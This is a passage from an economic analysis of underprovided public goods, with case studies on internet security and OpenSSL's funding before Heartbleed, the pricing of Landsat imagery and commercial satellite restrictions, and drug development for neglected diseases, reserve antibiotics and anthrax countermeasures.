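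By the late 1980s the government knew that this would not be enough. White House science reports in 1987 and 1989 stressed the need for security, and in 1991 an NSF official called it a big and growing concern. Yet Kesan and Shah conclude that the government never seriously dealt with security during NSFNET's lifetime. The most significant step was the creation of CERT, a team that collected reports of security problems and circulated warnings but did no basic research on preventing them. The NSF might, for instance, have paid for a way to verify who had sent an email. Kesan and Shah complain that almost nobody debated such options in public before control passed to private carriers, though they don't go so far as to say that the NSF should have funded this one.

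Copyright was the one social concern that got attention. Kesan and Shah explain this with public choice theory, which applies economics to politics. Copyright owners have good reason to lobby because they are few and each has much to lose, whereas each of millions of users would gain only a little from a safer network. Security therefore fell short while a public agency was in charge, for much the same reason that it falls short in markets.

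Hardware and software companies later had little reason to make up for this. In February 2000, attackers disabled several leading websites by taking over other people's computers and using them to flood the sites with traffic. The owners of the hijacked machines suffered much less than the websites, so they would not have paid much more for machines that were harder to hijack. In the earlier model of virus protection, such spillovers encourage free-riding. Buyers also struggle to tell secure products from insecure ones, which makes it hard to charge more for security. And a safer way of sending messages is of little use until recipients adopt it too. A month after the attacks, the head of the institute that housed CERT told the Senate that new versions of products had the same kinds of weakness as the old ones.

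Firms acted quickly when poor security blocked sales. Shoppers would not send card numbers over an open network, so in the mid-1990s Netscape developed SSL, an encryption system for its browser. SSL protected the parties who were paying, but charities, libraries and eventually Wikipedia could also use it or its successor, TLS, to encrypt their pages without developing their own system. A commercial use had produced a protective technology that civic users also needed. The problems began with maintaining the code that implemented it.

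### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free collection of code that performs this encryption. By 2014 most large companies used it, as did banks, phone makers and the US military. That April, researchers announced a flaw that had been in the code for two years and became known as Heartbleed. A computer using TLS can check that a connection still works by sending a short piece of data, along with its length, and asking the other computer to return it. OpenSSL did not check that length, so an attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent tens of thousands, and receive that letter followed by other contents of the computer's memory. Each request could reveal up to 64 kilobytes, according to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014), and the memory might contain passwords or encryption keys.

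Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, wrote in a blog post linked by Zeus News that donations typically came to about $2,000 a year. acmqueue, a magazine for programmers, calculated that this would pay for about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time, for a project with more than half a million lines of code. At the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's developers charged as consultants, it would have paid for eight hours. Only one team member, Stephen Henson, had no other full-time job. Marquess said in an article republished by Portside that the project had never had a security audit.

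The foundation that Marquess ran had more paying customers than it could serve. Its consulting never earned more than $1 million a year, but it had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody had time to work on. Almost all of these contracts were for something specific that the customer wanted, such as a new feature or help with an unusual system. They hardly ever included reviewing old code, which benefits every user equally. Some contracts may even have made matters worse. The Department of Defense had paid for years to have versions of OpenSSL certified for government use, and Marquess thought that this work distorted the code and diverted scarce people from improving it.

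More money might not have helped anyone find the flaw sooner. Its author was an experienced specialist, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code. Multinational companies and academic researchers could also read it, but nobody reported the problem until Google and Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it. Marquess noted that all complex software has bugs. Still, someone paid to reread old code would have had two years to notice the missing length check, and the many firms that could have paid for this work left it to others.

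Marquess wanted at least six full-time developers instead of one. Five more, each working 2,000 hours a year at the full consulting rate, would have cost $2.5 million a year, or $2,500 for each of America's thousand largest companies. Since the tool guarded so many of their secrets, it seems very likely that the extra developers would have saved the average company more than that in expected losses. But like the mayors in the pathogen-network example, each company would get the benefit, in this case safer code, whether or not it paid.

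The publicity brought about 200 donations in a week, worth some $9,000. Far more came from companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon, which each agreed to give $300,000 over three years, according to an article listed by LXer. The Linux Foundation, a trade body for open-source software, managed the fund and used part of it to pay two full-time OpenSSL developers. This was a great improvement, but it took a disaster that embarrassed every company at once. As acmqueue put it, "IT security is a game you can win only by losing first". Many other shared projects still had no such support.

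Forcing users to pay or holding maintainers to legal standards also has risks. Dan Kaminsky (2014), a security researcher, agreed that the global economy ran on "shockingly underfunded infrastructure". But he doubted that free encryption software could survive the audits and rules that governments usually impose on critical infrastructure.

By 2025 open-source maintenance had steadier sources of money, though most were still voluntary, and firms that paid nothing still got the repairs. Some companies let employees maintain code the company depends on, and others buy support contracts or sponsor individual programmers. The Open Source Pledge, which began in 2024, asks member companies to give at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Germany uses tax money to commission work on widely used code through its Sovereign Tech Agency. Funding worked much the same way in 2026, but maintainers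 had more to fix because AI was finding software flaws.

### What the value of open-source software can show

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, study and change, usually without paying. In a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou gave two estimates of its value, $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion, which differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

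The smaller figure is the replacement cost, or what it would cost to write the most widely used open-source programs from scratch once. The larger figure is the usage value, which the Open Logistics Foundation explains as what all the firms that use the programs would have to spend if each had to build or buy its own. If a program costs $1 million to write and 2,000 firms use it, the first method values it at $1 million and the second at $2 billion.

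No firm would rewrite all of this software for itself. If a program vanished, some users would join together to replace it, others would buy a substitute, and some would do without. A firm would rebuild the program alone only if that were its best option, so the cost of rebuilding is the most it could lose, apart from the disruption. The $8.8 trillion is therefore better read as an upper limit on firms' losses than as an estimate of what they would pay. It also leaves out people who use the software at home.

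The gap between the figures shows how much firms save by sharing code. The makers need not have received much of that benefit, since the same program can serve 2,000 firms even if none of them pays. But the gap would be just as large if every program had all the maintainers it could usefully employ, so it is not evidence of underfunding. Testing for underfunding would mean comparing the good one more maintainer would do with the cost, as in Samuelson's condition. Neither method measures this, and a one-off cost of rewriting leaves out yearly maintenance.

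In the same paper, about 5 percent of developers account for 93 percent of the replacement cost and 96 percent of the usage value, as heise online's *Harvard study* reports. A funder could therefore protect most of the value without supporting millions of hobbyists, but losing a few tired people could do a great deal of damage. OpenSSL in 2014 was an extreme example of this dependence on a few people.

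### How the three claims fare

Commercial uses did take a larger share of the internet, but not simply through drift. For years a rule kept ordinary business off the public backbone, so some growth in commercial use was bound to follow when the rule ended, and the NSF had planned for it. "Commercial" use also becomes harder to define once people pay for their own connections, since someone who reads Wikipedia at home is both a company's customer and a civic user.

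The shortfall claim holds for security and the upkeep of shared code, but not for civic uses in general. Wikipedia can ask its readers for money, and most of them know what they are getting, whereas hardly anyone who relied on OpenSSL had heard of it. That difference in visibility probably explains OpenSSL's lack of money better than any lack of concern about security, because large companies paid soon after they learned what they depended on. However, OpenSSL is famous because it failed, so its case doesn't show how many other shared projects are short of money.

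Of these claims, the displacement claim has the least support. Universities lost a free backbone but gained access to a far larger network at a modest extra cost on average, and the NSF kept paying for the advanced connections that only scientists wanted. OpenSSL is the exception, because paid contracts and general maintenance needed the same handful of experts. A commercial network could expand by laying more cable, but the project could not quickly find more people like Stephen Henson. Still, the contracts also allowed some of those experts to keep working on OpenSSL at all.

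## What happened when satellite imaging was sold?

Landsat, a series of American government satellites, has recorded the world's land surface since 1972. The satellites pick up infrared as well as visible light, which helps foresters map burned areas and officials estimate harvests. NASA builds and launches them, and the US Geological Survey (USGS), the government's earth-science agency, keeps the archive. Any number of people can use the same image, so in the 1970s the USGS charged only for copying, at $8 to $50 for a photograph and $200 for a digital tape. Later operators charged many times as much, and since 2008 the images have been free. Because prices have varied so much, Landsat is a good test of what happens when a government tries to turn a public good into a business.

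### From public service to business

In 1979 President Carter assigned Landsat to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which ran the weather satellites, and asked for a plan to transfer it to private companies. In 1981 the White House budget office decided that data sales should cover operating costs. *The Availability of Landsat Data* (Draeger, Holm and colleagues, 1997) reports that NOAA expected prices five to ten times higher to raise revenue from about $3 million a year to between $30 million and $40 million.

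In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed to privatise the weather satellites as well as Landsat. Congress banned the sale of the weather satellites but supported the transfer of Landsat. *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program* (Normand 2021), a review written for Congress, points out that NOAA had long had a clear duty to provide weather data. Landsat was harder to classify, because the government used it to manage public land and companies used it to look for oil. Some of its supporters favoured privatisation because they feared the administration would otherwise cancel the programme.

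Under the Land Remote Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984, a company called EOSAT took over Landsat in 1985. EOSAT still relied heavily on public money. The government promised $250 million toward two new satellites and agreed to pay for their launches and for running the two already in orbit. The act also required EOSAT to sell unprocessed images to everyone on the same terms, which made it hard to charge a university less than an oil company.

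The administration then refused to pay the full subsidy. After years of argument with Congress, a revised contract covered only one new satellite, Landsat 6, which failed to reach orbit.

### Fewer photographs and more tapes

Draeger and colleagues list American sales and average prices for each year from 1979 to 1989. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of revenue.

| Year | Film items sold | Average film price | Digital tapes sold | Average tape price | Approximate revenue |
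|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 134,482 | $15 | 2,982 | $200 | $2.6 million |
| 1982 | 115,025 | $20 | 4,974 | $250 | $3.5 million |
| 1984 | 34,964 | $60 | 5,042 | $500 | $4.6 million |
| 1986 | 19,061 | $125 | 7,808 | $1,000 | $10.2 million |
| 1989 | 3,623 | $150 | 9,103 | $1,000 | $9.6 million |

Higher prices brought in more money, but revenue levelled off at about $10 million a year, far below NOAA's forecast and only a fraction of the programme's cost. The number of items sold fell by about 91 percent. Even after adjusting for inflation, film cost about six times as much in 1989 as in 1979, and tapes about three times as much.

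About three-quarters of the drop in film sales came before EOSAT took over, while NOAA was raising prices, so private ownership cannot explain most of it. A public agency that has to recover its costs can also price users out.

### How much of the fall did prices cause?

Some customers would have given up photographs anyway, because computers were making digital images more useful. Foreign ground stations, which received Landsat data directly and set their own prices, also sold more digital products and fewer photographs. Draeger and colleagues say it is unclear whether users' needs, prices or suppliers' decisions caused this shift.

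The growth in tape sales does not show that customers did not care about price. Computing power was increasing and mapping software was spreading, so sales would probably have grown faster at the old price. Some of the tapes sold in 1989 were also better, because they came from a sharper instrument that first flew in 1982.

EOSAT blamed some of its losses on government-subsidized competitors such as the French SPOT satellites, but sales of Landsat film had already fallen by more than two-thirds by the time the first SPOT satellite flew in 1986. The fall in Landsat sales exaggerates the loss to science if customers simply switched to other images. Some scientists did switch to free or cheaper images from weather satellites, which show much less detail, because they could not afford Landsat. In those cases competition softened the effect of high prices and did not cause the fall in sales.

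University purchases are the clearest evidence of harm. In 1976 academic customers bought more than 25,000 photographs and 270 tapes for $177,000. In 1988 they paid almost twice as much, $330,000, for about 400 photographs and 380 tapes. The extra tapes are unlikely to have made up for the missing photographs, especially as EOSAT restricted sharing. The company did later offer academics a small selection of images for a nominal fee.

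John Schott, a professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told the USGS that for years his graduate students focused on a single Landsat image because they couldn't afford more. Virginia Tech owned four or five images, which its teachers used over and over.

Poorer countries had similar trouble. At a United Nations meeting in 1988, the heads of national imaging centres complained one after another about the price of Landsat and SPOT data. A country that spent scarce foreign currency on a tape might not be allowed to share it with its neighbours. By then a few government agencies and some ambitious companies were buying most of the images.

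### Congress changes its mind

In the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*, the U.S. Congress repealed the 1984 act and returned Landsat to public management. It found that the cost of data had impeded science and other public uses, and that full commercialisation "cannot be achieved within the foreseeable future". It kept commercialisation as a long-term goal.

The new act required images from the next satellite, Landsat 7, to be available to everyone at the cost of fulfilling the request. That cost included copying and delivery but not the satellite, which taxpayers had already bought. From 1999 an image cost about $600, compared with $3,000 to $4,000 in the years before.

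High prices were only one reason for the reversal. Normand also mentions the growth of climate research, foreign competition, the difficulty of making Landsat profitable, and its usefulness to American forces in the Gulf War. The act made the Department of Defense responsible for about half the cost of Landsat 7, although the department soon left the partnership. Military demand therefore helped save a programme that its scientific users could not pay for.

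### What happened when the images became free

In 2008 the USGS stopped charging for Landsat images altogether. The archive had been distributing 53 standard images, or scenes, a day, each about 185 kilometres across. After the change it distributed 5,775 a day, 109 times as many.

Science did not become 109 times as productive, because a researcher who pays $600 will choose one cloudless scene, whereas a researcher who pays nothing may download 50 and discard most of them. Internet delivery was also replacing physical tapes, which would have increased use at any price. But free access also made new kinds of research possible. Scientists could study every image of one place to see how it changed over decades, which had been far too expensive before. Global Forest Watch, a website that tracks deforestation, depends on long series of images.

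The download figures also leave out much of the use. Google and Amazon host their own copies of the archive, so people can analyse images there without downloading any from the USGS.

### What are free images worth?

In *Economic Valuation of Landsat Imagery* (2019), Straub, Koontz and Loomis estimated that Landsat images gave their direct users $3.45 billion in benefits in 2017. They surveyed registered users in 2018, and 28 percent of those in the US federal government and 16 percent of the others responded.

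People taking the survey were asked to imagine that Landsat was no longer available and that they had to pay for any replacement from their existing budget. They then said whether they would buy one equivalent scene at a given price. The first price was chosen at random from 13 between $55 and $4,400, and the second was higher if they said yes and lower if they said no. Straub and colleagues used the answers to estimate how many people would pay at each price.

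Half of American users would pay $56 a scene, and only 17 percent would pay $183. With so few replies at each price, both shares are uncertain: the first could be anywhere from 25 to 70 percent, and the second from 6.5 to 38 percent. The $183 is also the mean value of a scene to American users. It is much higher than the $56 median because a small group, mainly long-standing users who download little, value the images very highly. For users abroad the mean was $203. The total comes from multiplying these means by the number of scenes downloaded:

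11.25 million × $183 + 6.86 million × $203 ≈ $3.45 billion

This probably overstates what direct users would pay. The $183 is an average across people, but heavy users account for a disproportionate share of the scenes, and in the survey, people who downloaded more valued each scene less. Among newer users who download a lot, the mean was $89. Applying that figure to every American download would cut the American total from $2.06 billion to $1 billion. The full $3.45 billion is also about $27,000 a year for each registered user, which seems far more than most students and academics could pay from an existing budget.

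The figure may also be too low. By 2018 Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites were providing free images too, so many people were saying only how much more they would pay for Landsat than for a free alternative. Some may have given low answers because they had heard that the government was considering fees. About a fifth refused to pay even $1. Straub and colleagues excluded them as protesters, though some may not have needed Landsat while Sentinel-2 was free. The estimate also excludes people who benefit indirectly, such as Google Earth users.

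Even $1 billion a year would be far more than the programme costs. NASA and the USGS together spent just over $1 billion on Landsat 8, which should last about a decade. But whether Landsat is underfunded depends on what another satellite would add to those already in orbit, including Europe's.

The survey provides a stronger case against charging. A $56 fee would drive away about half of American users and save very little, because supplying one more copy costs almost nothing. In 2019 a government advisory group recommended against fees for standard images because it expected them to raise little money and discourage companies that build products from the data. Other federal agencies would also have to pay, which would only move public money from one budget to another.

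### Gold and science

Landsat has helped businesses too. In *The Private Impact of Public Data* (2022), the economist Abhishek Nagaraj studied its effect on the search for gold. Satellite images can reveal geological faults where gold may lie. Landsat photographed some regions earlier than others, and clouds spoiled many early images. Nagaraj used these differences to separate the effect of the images from that of other changes. The images nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries and raised the share made by new firms from about 10 to 25 percent.

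The study shows that a public programme can create commercial opportunities that would never appear in its own sales figures, and that much of the gain may go to small companies that could not have paid for a satellite. The gold companies' gains are not a reason to make images free, because these companies can afford to pay for them. The study measures the effect of images becoming available, whatever they cost.

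Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan looked more directly at price in *Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science* (2020). They examined about 24,000 publications that used Landsat and found that lower prices and looser sharing rules led to more and better research. Scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained most. Newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes, so high prices had limited both who could do the research and which parts of the world they studied.

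### Who pays for Landsat now?

Landsat still depends on money from Congress. In the 2021 fiscal year the USGS received $106.9 million for land imaging, most of it for satellite operations. By the end of that year NASA had spent $699 million of a planned maximum of $885 million on Landsat 9, which it launched in September 2021.

Its successor, Landsat Next, has had less secure support. In its May 2025 budget request, the White House called the mission "gold-plated", put its cost at $2 billion and proposed restructuring it while NASA looked for cheaper ways to continue the record. Free access protects users from high prices, but it leaves the programme without income of its own if Congress or the White House loses interest.

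### Commercial satellites and military customers

The 1992 act also allowed private companies to operate satellites under licence and to choose their own customers and prices. These companies could offer sharper images than Landsat. One pixel of a standard Landsat image covers a square 30 metres wide, about the size of a baseball diamond, which is enough to follow a forest fire but not to identify a vehicle. Some private satellites now show details half a metre across, and armed forces are especially willing to pay for these images.

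Three NASA scientists founded Planet Labs in 2010, and its stated mission is to photograph the whole world every day and make change visible. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. In the three months to April 2026, commercial customers paid it $17 million and civil government agencies paid $16 million, according to Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). Total revenue was $94.2 million (Zacks, *PL Q1 Earnings Call Highlights Defense and AI Push*). That leaves about $61 million, or 65 percent, from defence and intelligence customers.

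The military share then grew. Planet Labs' *Planet Reports Financial Results for Second Quarter of Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives revenue of $116.1 million for the three months to July, up 58 percent from a year earlier. Via Satellite's *Planet’s Sovereign Wins Drive Nearly 60% Revenue Growth in Q2* (2026) reports that revenue grew more than 90 percent from defence and intelligence, more than 15 percent from commercial customers and more than 5 percent from civil government. These rates imply that defence and intelligence now provide roughly 70 percent of revenue.

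A private company's technology moved mainly toward military use, and much less toward ordinary commerce. European governments are spending more on defence and want satellites under their own control. Sweden's armed forces signed a contract that Planet valued at about $100 million. By comparison, the German interior ministry's latest civil contract is worth at most €25 million over five years.

Planet's accounts show little sign that military customers are displacing the others. Sales to both other groups grew, and the company says businesses are buying tools it developed for defence, such as one for tracking ships. It also supplies images that Rwanda uses for farming and disaster response, and that New Mexico uses to manage 9 million acres of public land. More military revenue may help pay for satellites that also serve these customers.

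### When the largest customer wants images withheld

During the 2026 war with Iran, the press and aid groups lost access to many commercial images. In April, Planet announced an indefinite hold on images of the Middle East taken since 9 March. Its chief executive, Will Marshall, said core customers still had immediate access. The aim was to delay publication that might endanger military operations. Planet would still supply the media where it saw no security risk. In *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, Kelevitch (2026) writes that American companies withheld images at the US government's request.

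Planet could have sent the same picture to an army and a newspaper at almost no extra cost, but it could also exclude the newspaper. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to monitor conflicts, argues that companies comply with requests to withhold images because the US government is their biggest customer. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) describes a blackout for much of the year that affected journalists, humanitarian groups and researchers. Such groups had previously used satellite images to document mass graves in Ukraine and destruction in Gaza.

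Planet reopened access to about 250,000 of the images in early July, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), a report on an Israeli news site. But in late November, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports, the US government was again asking companies to limit images of the region because it feared that Iran would use them to target American troops.

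That fear is reasonable, since a recent, sharp picture of a base can help an enemy aim. A short delay might protect soldiers without much effect on historians and war-crimes investigators, but it would do much more harm to aid workers deciding which road to use tomorrow. The same restriction can also hide a government's mistakes, and while the images are withheld, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is protecting soldiers or hiding mistakes.

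Public satellites filled part of the gap. As Kelevitch recounts, reporters at the *Washington Post* examined 15 American military sites in the Gulf states and in May reported at least 228 damaged structures or pieces of equipment. They started with 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. An Iranian source alone would have been hard to trust, and the American government could not get the European images withdrawn by pressuring its suppliers. But Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide, so its images can confirm that a large building has burned but often cannot show what happened to a single house.

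## What did biotechnology develop, and what did it leave undeveloped?

Planet Labs can use the same satellites to photograph a port for a navy and a farm for a ministry. A drug company is less able to serve both kinds of customer, because a medicine for one disease rarely treats another. Biotechnology, which uses living cells and their molecules to make medicines and other products, is therefore a harder test of whether commercial uses can sustain protective ones.

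### How a drug earns money

While a drug is under patent, its maker can charge far more than a dose costs to produce. That margin has to pay for the research, including research on the drugs that failed. Over the years of protected sales it comes to roughly:

R = N × D × M × Y

N is the number of patients who take the drug each year, D is the number of days each takes it, M is the margin on a day's treatment, and Y is the number of years before cheap copies go on sale. Trials use up part of a patent's 20 years, so the hypothetical products below have ten years of protected sales.

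| Invented product | Patients a year | Days each | Margin a day | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily pill for cholesterol | 1,000,000 | 365 | $1 | $3.65 billion |
| Yearly pill against intestinal worms | 10,000,000 | 1 | $0.20 | $20 million |
| Antibiotic held in reserve | 5,000 | 10 | $500 | $250 million |
| Treatment for an anthrax attack | None in most years | – | – | Probably nothing |

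*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon et al., 2015) cites estimates that a new drug costs $800 million to $1 billion to develop. At $1 billion, only the cholesterol pill is worth developing commercially. The worm pill would need a margin of $10 a dose, which patients who live on a few dollars a day can't afford. The antibiotic would need $2,000 a day, while older antibiotics that still cure most infections cost very little. The anthrax treatment wouldn't be profitable at any price unless somebody paid to stockpile it.

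A drug's profit depends as much on the length of treatment as on the number of patients. At the same daily margin, a one-day cure earns 1/365 of what a daily pill earns in a year, though any patient would prefer the cure. Companies can charge much more for a cure, as they did for hepatitis C, but only where insurers or governments will pay.

### Drugs for the diseases of the poor

Neglected diseases mainly affect people in poor countries. Researchers usually count malaria and tuberculosis among them, but the World Health Organization (WHO) leaves both off its narrower list of "neglected tropical diseases." A cure for an infection is partly a protective technology, because a patient who recovers stops passing it on.

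The best-known count, which Patrice Trouiller and co-authors published in 2002, found that only 16 of 1,393 new drugs marketed from 1975 to 1999 (1.1 percent) were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which caused about 12 percent of the world's ill health. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson repeated the count by the same method in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases* (2010) and got 32, so the original figure was apparently half what it should have been. They also found that five of the original 16 did not win approval in those years. The higher count is still only 2.3 percent of the new drugs.

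Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013), in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, covered the next 12 years. They compared new products with disease burden in disability-adjusted life-years, which combine years of life lost to early death with years lived in poor health. They also counted new chemical entities separately from new uses and new formulations of old drugs.

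| Disease group | Share of burden (2004) | Share of 850 new products | Share of 336 new chemical entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5% | 12% | 24% |
| Heart and circulation | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| All neglected diseases | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 5% | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Malaria | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Tuberculosis | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| WHO's neglected tropical diseases | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Before rounding, the diseases on the WHO's narrower list accounted for 1.2 percent of the burden and 0.6 percent of the products. That gap is smaller than the one for diarrhoeal diseases. No new chemical entities were for diseases on the list, although a share proportional to their burden would have been about four.

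However, a disease's burden is a poor guide to what another dollar of research would achieve. Rehydration salts and clean water can prevent most deaths from diarrhoea without any new drug. No drug or vaccine exists for Guinea worm disease, yet human cases fell to 10 in 2025, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Uneven And Fragile Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases*.

Pedrique and colleagues came closer to measuring a shortfall by asking which of 49 neglected diseases lacked adequate prevention or treatment. Eleven had no serious gap, 25 had gaps that researchers were working on, and 13 had gaps but no clinical trials. The few new drugs for neglected diseases were also unusually useful. The WHO put 14 of 29 (48 percent) on its list of essential medicines, compared with 26 of 727 (4 percent) new drugs for other conditions. The list exists to meet basic health needs, so it may favour drugs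 for neglected diseases, but such a large difference is hard to explain that way.

The pattern has lasted. Malan, Lasseur and colleagues (2024), in *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*, counted the official names that developers request for new substances around the time of early human trials. Drugs against infections and parasites received 24 percent of the names in 1953–62. In 2013–22, cancer and immune-system drugs received 56 percent. The newest drug against parasitic worms to reach the market, moxidectin, got its name in 1990. But names for heart and brain drugs also declined, even though many rich patients need them, so patients' poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Cheap older pills already work well for many heart patients, which leaves less room for new drugs to improve treatment.

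### When the drug already exists

Scientific difficulty may explain some of the low numbers for tropical diseases, but it was not always the obstacle. In the late 1990s, doctors still treated sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection that nearly always kills without treatment, with melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that killed about one patient in 20. A safer drug, eflornithine, existed, but its maker had stopped producing it in 1995 because it earned no profit, as Anderson (2026) recounts in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*. Eflornithine had started out as a cancer treatment.

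Another substance, fexinidazole, got its official name in 1977. It became a sleeping sickness treatment about four decades later, after the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit developer, took it up with the drug company Sanofi. In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole, a drug from the same partnership that cures the disease with a single dose of tablets. Countries now report fewer than 1,000 cases a year in total (Kaiser 2026, *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*). A drug that eliminates a disease also eliminates its own market, so a company that hoped to sell it would lose out.

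Funding alone does not explain which diseases get new treatments. Cohen and colleagues found that tuberculosis had received about as much research funding as malaria, yet from 2000 to May 2009 malaria got 11 new products and tuberculosis none. In 2012 the United States approved bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug from a partnership between industry and a non-profit group. Patients have since received about 800,000 courses of it, according to *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026). But more approvals do not always mean new science. The United States approved benznidazole, a treatment for the parasitic Chagas disease, in 2017, after it had been on sale elsewhere for 46 years.

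Donors now hold much of the power that paying customers have in other fields, and they have been cutting back. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) put research funding for neglected diseases at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. Funding fell by almost $97 million more in 2024, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*. DNDi cut its research spending by 23 percent in 2025. Anderson reports that in 2026 a senior German research official told the non-profit developers they were "an amazingly good deal" but warned that funders could no longer guarantee their survival.

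### Does a bigger market bring more drugs?

A good new drug can enlarge its own market, so comparing sales with inventions cannot show which causes which. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boomers aged, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. Drug companies had no influence on how many people were born in 1950, so any link between these shifts and new drugs probably reflects the market's effect on research.

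One study found that a 1 percent larger potential market led to about 5 percent more new non-generic drugs. Economists call this ratio an elasticity, and 5 is extremely high. Dubois and colleagues used newer data and methods, counted only new chemical entities, and estimated an elasticity of 0.23. At that elasticity, a 10 percent larger market would lead to roughly 2 percent more new drugs, compared with roughly 50 percent more under the earlier estimate.

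Both studies suggest that companies develop more drugs where they expect more revenue, but the twentyfold difference between their estimates matters a great deal to anyone hoping to redirect research. With an elasticity of 0.23, doubling a market would yield only about 17 percent more new drugs, and Dubois and colleagues estimate that each additional drug requires an extra $2.5 billion in revenue on average. The lower elasticity seems more plausible because it fits what drugs cost to develop. Neither elasticity is a safe basis for predicting what would happen for a disease whose patients have almost no money.

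A larger market can also attract socially wasteful research. The three American vaccine policies made clinical trials two and a half times as likely, but in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein judged the extra research wasteful for several of the diseases, though only slightly. For one disease, the new research brought greater benefits than vaccinating more people with the existing product.

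Whether the neglect of poor patients counts as a shortfall again depends on which distribution of income one accepts. If a year of healthy life is worth the same in Congo as in Canada, the shortfall is very large. In 1999 the world spent $307 on research for each year of healthy life lost to non-infectious respiratory diseases, and $3 for each year lost to neglected tropical diseases, according to *Innovation in neglected tropical disease drug discovery and development*.

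### Antibiotics that doctors save for later

New antibiotics sell badly even in rich countries. Every course of treatment gives bacteria another chance to evolve resistance, so good stewardship means using older drugs where possible and saving the newest for bacteria that nothing else will kill. This keeps a new drug effective for longer, but its maker earns less because doctors use fewer doses.

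A patient having a hip replaced is safer if the hospital pharmacy has a last-resort antibiotic, but nobody charges for that safety unless the patient needs the drug. The drug may also be needed most after its patent has run out, if resistance takes 15 years to spread.

Achaogen, a California company, spent 15 years developing drugs against carbapenem-resistant *Enterobacteriaceae*. These bacteria can kill up to half the people they infect, according to *When A Drug Is Too Effective To Succeed*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article. In June 2018 American regulators approved the company's first drug, plazomicin, for complicated urinary tract infections. MedCity News reported that plazomicin brought in $783,000 that year, while the company's operating losses exceeded $189 million. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy the following April.

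Stewardship was only part of the problem. Over a similar period, a rival drug, ceftazidime-avibactam, sold an estimated $92.7 million and another, meropenem-vaborbactam, $7.9 million, according to *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* (2019) from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Hospitals were buying new drugs for resistant infections, but mostly from one supplier. Plazomicin was also approved for only a narrow group of patients. With several companies competing for so few patients, the market looks more crowded than neglected, though doctors treating resistant infections want more than one drug in reserve.

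Even the more successful products earned little. Of the antibiotics launched in the United States over the previous ten years, all but two sold less than $150 million a year, which barely covered the cost of keeping them on the market, according to BioWorld's *A decade of incentives to promote antibiotic development*. Plazomicin survived because Cipla, an Indian drug maker, bought it without paying for the 15 years of research behind it. Patients kept the drug, but investors learned that they could lose everything even after regulators approved a product. A flat yearly subscription would avoid the conflict by paying the maker however few doses doctors used.

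WHO (2025) counted 90 antibacterial drugs in clinical development, down from 97 in 2023. The decline partly reflects a WHO ruling that some drugs were not innovative, according to Nature (2025), which also reports 232 programmes at an earlier stage. The small number of innovative drugs is more worrying than the decline. According to ESCMID's *WHO reports on antibacterial agents, diagnostics and AMR surveillance*, 50 of the 90 are traditional antibiotics and only 15 are innovative. Just five work against at least one of the bacteria the WHO considers critical.

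### One buyer for an anthrax vaccine

A medical countermeasure is a product for use in an emergency such as a biological attack. Hardly anyone buys an anthrax vaccine for personal use, so the American government is the only large customer. If a company has already spent $500 million on research, it will accept any price above the cost of production because it has nobody else to sell to. A company that expects this will not start the research unless the government commits itself first.

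After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which authorised the health department to buy countermeasures for a national stockpile. The programme had $5.6 billion, and officials hoped that large contracts would persuade companies to develop new products. The first contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian biotechnology firm. According to the Pink Sheet's *Anthrax Vaccine Is HHS' First Contract Award Under Project BioShield*, the contract would pay the company $877.5 million, or $11.70 a dose, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years.

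VaxGen never delivered its vaccine. Regulators stopped its human trials, the company missed a deadline to restart them, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* reports that the programme had attracted small firms rather than the large drug companies it wanted. The government deserves some of the blame. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found confusion over what would count as an acceptable vaccine. According to GAO, this significantly reduced VaxGen's ability to meet its deadlines and led other companies to doubt whether officials could define what they wanted.

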